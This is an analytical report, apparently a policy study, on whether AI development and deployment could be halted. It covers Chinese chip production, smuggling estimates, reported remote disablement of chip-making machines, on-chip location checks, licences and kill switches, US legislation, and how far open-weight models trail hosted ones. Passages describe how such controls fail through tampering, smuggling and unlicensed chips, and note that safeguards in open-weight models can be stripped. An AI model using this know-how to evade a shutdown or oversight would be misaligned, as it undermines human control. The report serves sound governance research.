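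Epoch AI found that Huawei became China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is still less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100.

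Memory limits Huawei's chip production most. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and much of the rest of that year's production also used foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has partly avoided the problem by fitting about half of its 2026 chips with slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.

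The Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia shows how much computing capacity these chips can provide at one site. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, that it has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, with growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents expected by early 2028. A site at 7 per cent of the leader's size will struggle to match the leader's largest training runs. But Horinger is not small in absolute terms, as it is towards the upper end of the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett gave as the number needed to train the most advanced models.

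Running finished models on Chinese chips has also become practical. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei hardware, and said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the median wait for a first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek had stored most of the input from earlier requests, which reduces the computation needed. TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* reports that the company put income at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices, which suggests a commercial service more than a demonstration.

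SemiAnalysis earlier reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western hardware. But in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. If they are right, a cutoff by every foreign supplier would slow DeepSeek's growth but leave its existing service running.

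### How many chips get through anyway

Smuggling weakens a refusal to sell, and nobody can measure it directly. The US think tank Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. It estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips made up 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

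Epoch AI later estimated the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. To estimate how many chips left legitimate supply chains, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases to get a median of about 530,000. To estimate how many were on sale inside China, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handled, as CNAS had done, and got about 700,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to cover 2025 and got 452,000.

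The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on overlapping press reports and two build on the CNAS model. The range is wide mainly because investigators don't know what share of smuggling they detect. Epoch AI's median guess is a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Official statistics offer a partial check that doesn't depend on that guess. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

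Two cases, involving the US server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the allegedly diverted computing power on Epoch AI's list. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, US authorities arrested a Super Micro co-founder and two colleagues in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, and three other people days later over $170 million worth of servers. These are accusations, and the Super Micro indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. In November, House Democrats asked for records on whether officials had mishandled an investigation of chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

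C4ADS (2026), a research group that maps illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China despite the arrests, partly through South-East Asia. In December SemiAnalysis put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of chips, as AIAIAI.FYI reported. Sastry and colleagues give 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, so 1.5 gigawatts would equal about 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. This conversion is rough because newer chips do more work per watt.

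Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of the AI computing power in China but only 3 per cent of the global stock. If every supplier stopped production, smugglers could only move existing chips. If suppliers cut off only some buyers, smuggled chips would still reach those buyers, much as they have under export controls, unless officials could check where chips end up, which location verification is meant to allow.

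### Switching off the machines that make chips

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported a faster way to stop production. Its anonymous sources said ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The South China Morning Post relayed that US officials had raised the danger with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts, and that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion. The Bangkok Post noted that ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so the reports rest on anonymous sources.

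If the ability exists, it would overcome the main weakness of ASML's position, that customers keep the machines they have bought. TSMC is the biggest buyer of EUV machines, according to The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024), so ASML could stop much of the world's leading-edge production without waiting for parts to wear out. But the percentages in the table above would still apply. The same factories also make processors for phones and cars, so a false halt would harm many industries besides AI. The sources described a plan to keep the factories out of an invader's hands. A company or government willing to use that plan in a war might not consider using it because an AI system looked dangerous.

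### Whether the leverage is shrinking

Analysts who think supply leverage is strong point to the gap between US-aligned and Chinese chipmaking. US-aligned companies have a monopoly on the best lithography, the software for designing advanced chips, and some of the materials for making them. Epoch AI forecasts that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 13-fold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, or a 33-fold increase if Nvidia's output grew 2.5 times in the meantime. Either would still be an enormous expansion for one company to manage in a year.

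The opposing case is that China's own chip industry is growing. According to Rhodium Group, foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of China's chip-making equipment, but sales there by the five largest have fallen by 3 per cent a year since mid-2024, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 per cent a year. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has raised its share of the world's capacity for ordinary memory from 10 to over 16 per cent since 2024. Rhodium Group calculates that Chinese factories could make processors for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 on pessimistic assumptions and more than 6 million on optimistic ones, although the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit how many Huawei could finish.

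Both sides can be right, because they mostly ask whether China will catch up with the United States. A halt depends on how much AI could continue without foreign suppliers in absolute terms. Huawei's output for 2026 is tiny beside Nvidia's, but by the stock calculation above, it equals nearly half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March of that year, and algorithms have improved since then, so the same chips could now do more.

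A complete refusal would stop some of that output. Going by Epoch AI's breakdown, Chinese companies probably supply the memory for about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 chips, but the factories that make the processors depend on foreign machines and maintenance. Withdrawing that maintenance, as the MATCH Act would require, is therefore the strongest supply measure still unused against China. It would work gradually, and China could retaliate by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets from the companies that build the machines.

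The measure will also become less effective as Chinese toolmakers improve. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. A holder that waited until then for clearer evidence of danger would have less power to stop new chips, and many more chips would already be running.

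## Engineering studies: chips that can be located, licensed or switched off

Customers keep their chips when suppliers stop selling, so ending sales would leave most AI running for years. Several research groups have therefore studied whether designers could let someone other than the owner find or stop a chip after it is sold. A feature of this kind, called a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a function in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) that reports on or limits the chip's use. Location verification, expiring licences and remote disablement are the most relevant to a halt, and they would give very different amounts of power to whoever controls them.

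### What each function would let a holder do

Location verification checks where a chip is. In the most closely studied method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply, which only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds must come from within a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds, for instance, is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further. If the chip stops answering, officials have a reason to investigate, but the chip keeps working.

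A chip with an expiring licence works only while it holds a valid digital certificate, which an authority would issue and renew at intervals. Ansari describes a version from a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, in which a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence lapsed. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls which features of a processor a customer can use. In a design by Petrie, an allowance runs down as the chip computes. When it reaches zero, essential circuitry stops and the chip is useless.

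In both designs, chips stop working unless their licences are renewed. Whoever controls renewal could therefore halt AI by refusing to renew, without sending an order to any machine. The halt would take effect as existing licences ran out, which could take up to a month if licences were monthly.

Remote disablement would let whoever controls the switch stop chosen chips on demand. If the switch needs an order to turn a chip off, a chip that never receives the order keeps running. Most of the designs in Ansari's survey instead withhold a licence from particular chips, which then slow down or stop. Region locking, proposed by Brass and Aarne, would also disable a chip whose location nobody could verify.

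| Function | What the holder could do | What happens when contact is lost | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Learn roughly where a chip is | The chip keeps running | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Expiring licence | Halt chips by not renewing | The chip slows or stops once its licence runs out | Needs research; near-term for weaker versions |
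| Remote disablement | Stop chosen chips on demand | The chip keeps running if the switch needs an order, and stops if it needs a licence | Needs research; politically speculative |

Failing off makes false halts more likely, because a network fault or a breakdown at the licensing authority would stop chips that nobody meant to stop. Failing on makes missed halts more likely, because chips would keep running through the same faults. Petrie and colleagues suggest that either all or a majority of a named group of governments should have to approve each renewal. Requiring all of them would create a single-veto rule, which causes many more false halts than majority voting.

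### How close the mechanisms are to working

Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, covers 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify what an owner says about them, and seven enforce rules. The survey rates each on a four-point scale adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use:

- Currently deployable: a working prototype or a production system exists.
- Near-term: the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.
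- Requires R&D: the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- Speculative: there is a concept but no clear way to build it.

The ratings come from published literature, not tests, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. Several mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

The deployable mechanisms mostly rely on people and paperwork. They include cloud companies' billing records, electricity readings, on-site inspections, export controls and account suspensions by cloud companies. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of experiments. But those results come from data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

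The mechanisms a treaty would need most are much less mature. They include meters that count a chip's calculations, records that would prove how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in the hardware. Ansari places all three in the "requires R&D" group. A national regulator can get by with simpler tools because it can order domestic companies to hand over records. Rival governments have no such authority over each other, so they would want evidence that does not depend on the other side's honesty.

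A simple form of metering would be relatively easy to build because Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track calculations and data transfers. The RAND report suggests adapting them to enforce limits set by a licence. This would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat, since Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults.

Petrie's design instead spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against tampering. A third design, by Petrie and colleagues, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks,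 but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

A meter that counts a chip's calculations could in principle support a narrower halt than a licence that covers the whole chip. Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button" would have chips stop automatically after a set number of calculations. Such a limit could end a large training run without stopping smaller jobs. An expired licence would stop everything the chip did, including uses unrelated to the danger.

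RAND also proposes limiting fast connections to an approved group of chips, so that owners could not build a cluster big enough for the largest training runs. This would have little effect on finished models that run on a few chips. Ansari rates the proposal speculative, partly because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Most of the 20 mechanisms address training, and Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing models once they are running.

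### The timeline, and how far the studies agree

Ansari's timeline for on-chip mechanisms comes from a 2024 CNAS study by Aarne and colleagues. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough chips to carry them. If companies began in December 2026, enough chips would carry them 5.5 to 8 years later, between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A halt before then could not rely on licences or off-switches being widespread.

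Ansari argues that this is about as long as chip-making is likely to stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such features. The comparison is loose, because the survey gives no date for the end of that period and cites experts who think Chinese independence is "years if not decades away". But developing and deploying the features would take up much of the available time.

The studies agree that leading chips already contain useful features. According to RAND, the H100 has secret keys fixed at manufacture, checks that its firmware is genuine when it starts, and can prove facts about itself to a remote computer. The studies also agree that nobody has shown these features to be secure against an owner who has the chip in hand. RAND notes that Nvidia built them for cloud customers who share machines, and they do not protect the chip itself from physical attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms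 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025), which drew on a workshop of specialists from several fields, also called for more research.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would provide. Ansari's survey relies heavily on the RAND and CNAS reports and on Petrie's designs, and Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the main study of location checks that the survey cites. None of these authors had a working licensed AI chip to test.

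The studies differ more in their optimism. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", though they expect early versions to compromise on security and say that strong physical protection could take several years. Sastry and colleagues call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low because no functional prototype exists. These views are compatible, since an idea can be sound in principle and still be far from a product that a government could rely on in an emergency.

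### How the studies rate the risk of tampering

Ansari rates the risk according to who might tamper with a chip. Existing techniques could in principle deal with companies that want to avoid costs or reporting rules. Well-funded private groups could realistically attack some chips physically, but not on an industrial scale. States with specialist laboratories could defeat individual chips, but defeating thousands would be economically implausible. The more serious danger is that a state could compromise chips during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

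Ansari concludes that protection need not be perfect, as long as cheating costs companies and private groups more than complying and a state's tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear material, works on a similar principle.

That standard suits a treaty better than an emergency. If inspectors find evidence months later, other governments can respond to the violation, but the AI system will have kept running. The difficulty of tampering with chips in bulk would still help against the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips, but much less against someone running a finished model on a few.

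### What location checks can do, and their cost

Location verification is the closest of the three functions to regular use. Brass and Aarne concluded that a software version would be feasible, and estimated that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari considers the method harder to fool than satellite positioning.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is a more recent and more cautious assessment. It judged methods by whether officials could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and whether they could repeat it. It preferred a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases, over video inspections, inventory software or having owners mail in chips for examination.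 Physical inspections alone would cost more as the number of chips grew.

CSET concluded that location verification could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also found significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. Its conclusion differs from the $1 million estimate partly because Brass and Aarne priced a network of servers, whereas an enforcement system also needs inspectors, reliable records of where each chip belongs, and someone responsible for reporting a chip that has moved.

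CSET would make a single body responsible for that reporting, even when a chip changes hands several times. It suggests the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or trusted outside organisations for this role. It would have a certified outside organisation run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies could choose their own methods at first, and after a trial period the bureau could require the ones that worked best.

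Nvidia has since begun to expand its own system. On 30 November 2026 it announced stronger export-control compliance programmes. Non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the Bureau of Industry and Security can audit them. It uses data that servers report about themselves and the delay in their communications, and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

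That deployment is real but small, equal to less than 2 per cent of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, and cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. With an error of 20 miles, officials could still tell Malaysia from China but might not know which data centre a chip was in. Nvidia also supplies both the chips and the tool that checks them, the kind of conflict of interest CSET wanted to avoid.

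In a halt, a location system would mainly serve as an inventory of chips. A government could use it to identify which data centres to inspect or order to close, and might also find some smuggled chips. Somebody with authority over each building would still have to turn the chips off.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia accepts some location checks but firmly opposes remote disablement. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company says its chips contain no kill switches and never should. Its main argument is that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. An attacker who took control of it could disable hardware that thousands of unrelated organisations depend on. Nvidia lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic management and scientific computing among the uses of its chips. It argues that good security relies on several safeguards, so that no single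 flaw can shut down a system.

Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. The company also rejects a comparison with software for remotely erasing a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. It likens a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

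This objection is strongest against a secret switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor from open-source designs so that outsiders can examine it, and a buyer could know about an expiring licence before paying. But openness would still leave a single point of failure, because whoever held the keys for signing licences could stop every chip that depended on those licences, and so could a thief who obtained the keys and disrupted renewals. The same concentration of power would make the chokepoint effective for a halt. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

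Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose the switches, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off. Its security argument is sound regardless of that motive, and Ansari raises the same concern about concentrated control. Neither Nvidia nor Ansari estimates how often a well-protected switch would fail, so the harm from the extra false halts remains unknown.

### What Nvidia reportedly told a lawmaker

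Companies and lawmakers also disagree about whether tracking is possible. The Chip Security Act is a US bill to verify where exported chips are. When its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, they said the technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

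Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

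Foster's account is one person's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass. But he is better placed than most politicians to judge a technical answer, because he has worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips. He had earlier told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, less than three weeks after the interview, also makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general, though it does not show how well they would work against determined smugglers.

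Nothing in Foster's account suggests that Nvidia said it could switch chips off. The measures under discussion were those in the Chip Security Act.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable with techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect.

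That requirement concerns where a chip has gone. The options Newsroom America lists are facility inspections, company statements and a signal the chip would send when it comes online. None would disable a chip, and the Commerce Department could choose inspections, which would require no change to the hardware.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, criticises the bill for specifying "periodic" inspections. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, arrive at random or on short notice so that nobody has time to hide anything. Rehman also objects to the length of the deadlines, which were shorter in the 2025 version, though the Commerce Department could act before they expire.

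The bill's supporters are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version by mid-October. In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

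Political pressure to track chips has since grown. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Some lawmakers want to go further than locating chips. Foster's earlier plan, as he described it to Reuters, would have directed regulators to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which owners would need a licence to operate advanced chips and a chip could not connect until somebody had verified it. This would be much closer to the power a halt requires. But a licence checked only at startup is weaker than one that expires, because a chip already running could keep running.

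Even if Congress passed the Chip Security Act in December 2026, the mechanism might not be compulsory until December 2027. The Act would also leave out chips that American companies buy for use in the United States, where most of the world's new AI computing power has gone. An export law can therefore help keep chips from a rival, but it would not let anyone stop most of the world's AI.

### The chips already in use

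Location checks can work on some installed chips because they need only software and the chips' existing security features. Stronger licences and off-switches need new circuits, which nobody can add to a finished chip. A weaker licence could use the existing security features. Ansari rates that option as near-term, but the survey does not consider it secure against a state that physically possesses the chips.

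The delay matters because the stock of AI chips is growing quickly. On the shortest CNAS estimate, companies that began work in December 2026 would have the new functions ready in mid-2028. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the world will have about 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, roughly seven times its stock at the end of 2025, and none of those chips would have the new circuits.

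Fast growth would also help the new chips overtake the old ones. If every designer adopted the functions at once and total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, licensed chips would provide 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84 per cent after two. This is faster than the four years CNAS allowed for deployment, but it assumes that every company and government takes part from the first day.

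However, a large share is not enough for a complete halt. One-thousandth of the 150 million would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, which Barnett estimates is enough to train the most advanced models. Far fewer could keep existing models running. If chips last about five years, the last unlicensed ones would wear out between 2033 and 2035, depending on how long development took.

China could also continue to make chips without these functions. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but its designs would include a foreign-controlled licence only if the Chinese government agreed. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip development. Compulsory off-switches could have a similar effect, because buyers who distrust whoever controls the switch would have a reason to pay for slower chips that nobody else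 can switch off.

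## Measurements of open models: what would keep running

An expiring licence would stop a chip regardless of which model it was running. A halt aimed at models would have to go through the developers who host them, and it would miss every model whose weights are already public. How much would keep running depends on how capable those public models are and who has the hardware to use them.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

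A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its control over the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that the developer can no longer withdraw the model, ban a user or monitor misuse. Other people can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines. They can often undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. When AISI gave hacking tasks to two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the models' safeguards barely hindered the work.

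The leading open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. Its equally large predecessor, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the US chip designer AMD (2026).

Published weights can also be improved. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a large body of text. The extra training raised the model's score on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents, from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent above the average (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Moonshot was training its own model, but others with the weights and enough hardware could continue the post-training during a halt.

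### What it takes to run one

Training a model takes many more chips than running it because during training the chips must process trillions of words and constantly exchange corrections to the weights. To run the finished model, the chips only have to hold the weights in memory and calculate one token after another.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At about 40 per cent of their peak speed, 2,000 H100 GPUs would need about 12 weeks to do this. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the larger Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour. The model was answering requests 11 minutes after the software started.

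Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips as the easiest way to run Kimi K3. Moonshot itself advises at least 64 chips, according to 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026). The figures probably differ because a company serving many customers needs more speed than somebody who only wants a working copy. The Chinese article also gives local prices, shown here with dollar amounts at the article's exchange rate.

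| Model | Parameters | Chips | Price of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | about 753 billion | 8 H200 | 1.88 million yuan ($270,000) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 16 H200 | 3.76 million yuan ($530,000) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 64 B200 | 25.6 million yuan ($3.6 million), chips only |

These prices exclude most households but not universities, medium-sized companies, well-funded criminal groups or any government. Anyone who can rent chips doesn't need to buy them. A home computer can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro, since even a compressed version takes about 1.4 terabytes. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

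### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. He took each open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time, and looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

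The best open model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and DeepSeek-R1 130.

Epoch AI compared models on its own index, which combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the latest leading model that was not significantly better than the best open one, given the uncertainty in the scores. By this measure, open models lagged by four months on average. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's estimated score to be higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead used data from the evaluation group METR to compare the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people.

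To measure hacking ability, AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

| Source | What it measured | When | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
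| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading companies also don't release all of their most capable models, so comparisons with public models miss the strongest systems. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind, which is an experienced observer's assessment rather than a stated calculation.

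Averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming in a realistic computer environment, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of Moonshot's results, lists scores of 31.5 for Kimi and 65.0 for a proprietary model on ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild an entire program. On a set of very hard academic questions, the scores were 39.4 and 65.8. In Agent Arena's ranking by real use, Kimi was first among open models but 13th overall.

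A single ranking can also change within weeks. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, a separate scale (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

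Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up with hosted ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months, for models released in most of 2025, to 4–7 months. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. All of these estimates put the leading open models less than a year behind.

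### Cheaper training, distillation and scattered sites

If a halt stopped only hosted models, other developers could still train new open ones, and the computing power they need for a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and scores 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scores 133 and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many. This comparison implies that the computing power needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, close to the bottom of the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett collected.

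However, comparisons between companies reflect more than better algorithms. In the same data, DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the operations. Algorithms are unlikely to have improved eightfold in three months. The companies may have chosen different data and model sizes, and the estimates are uncertain.

Distillation may also explain part of the difference. Distilling a model means training it on the outputs of a stronger one, and estimates of its training cost leave out what the stronger model cost. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. The copy trained on R1's written solutions solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the one that learned by its own trial and error solved 47 per cent.

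Open-model developers can collect new outputs from hosted models only while those models are available. If they depend heavily on training on these outputs (distillation), halting the hosted frontier models would slow them too. They could still distil from the best open models and from any hosted-model outputs they had already saved. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of open models' progress comes from hosted ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

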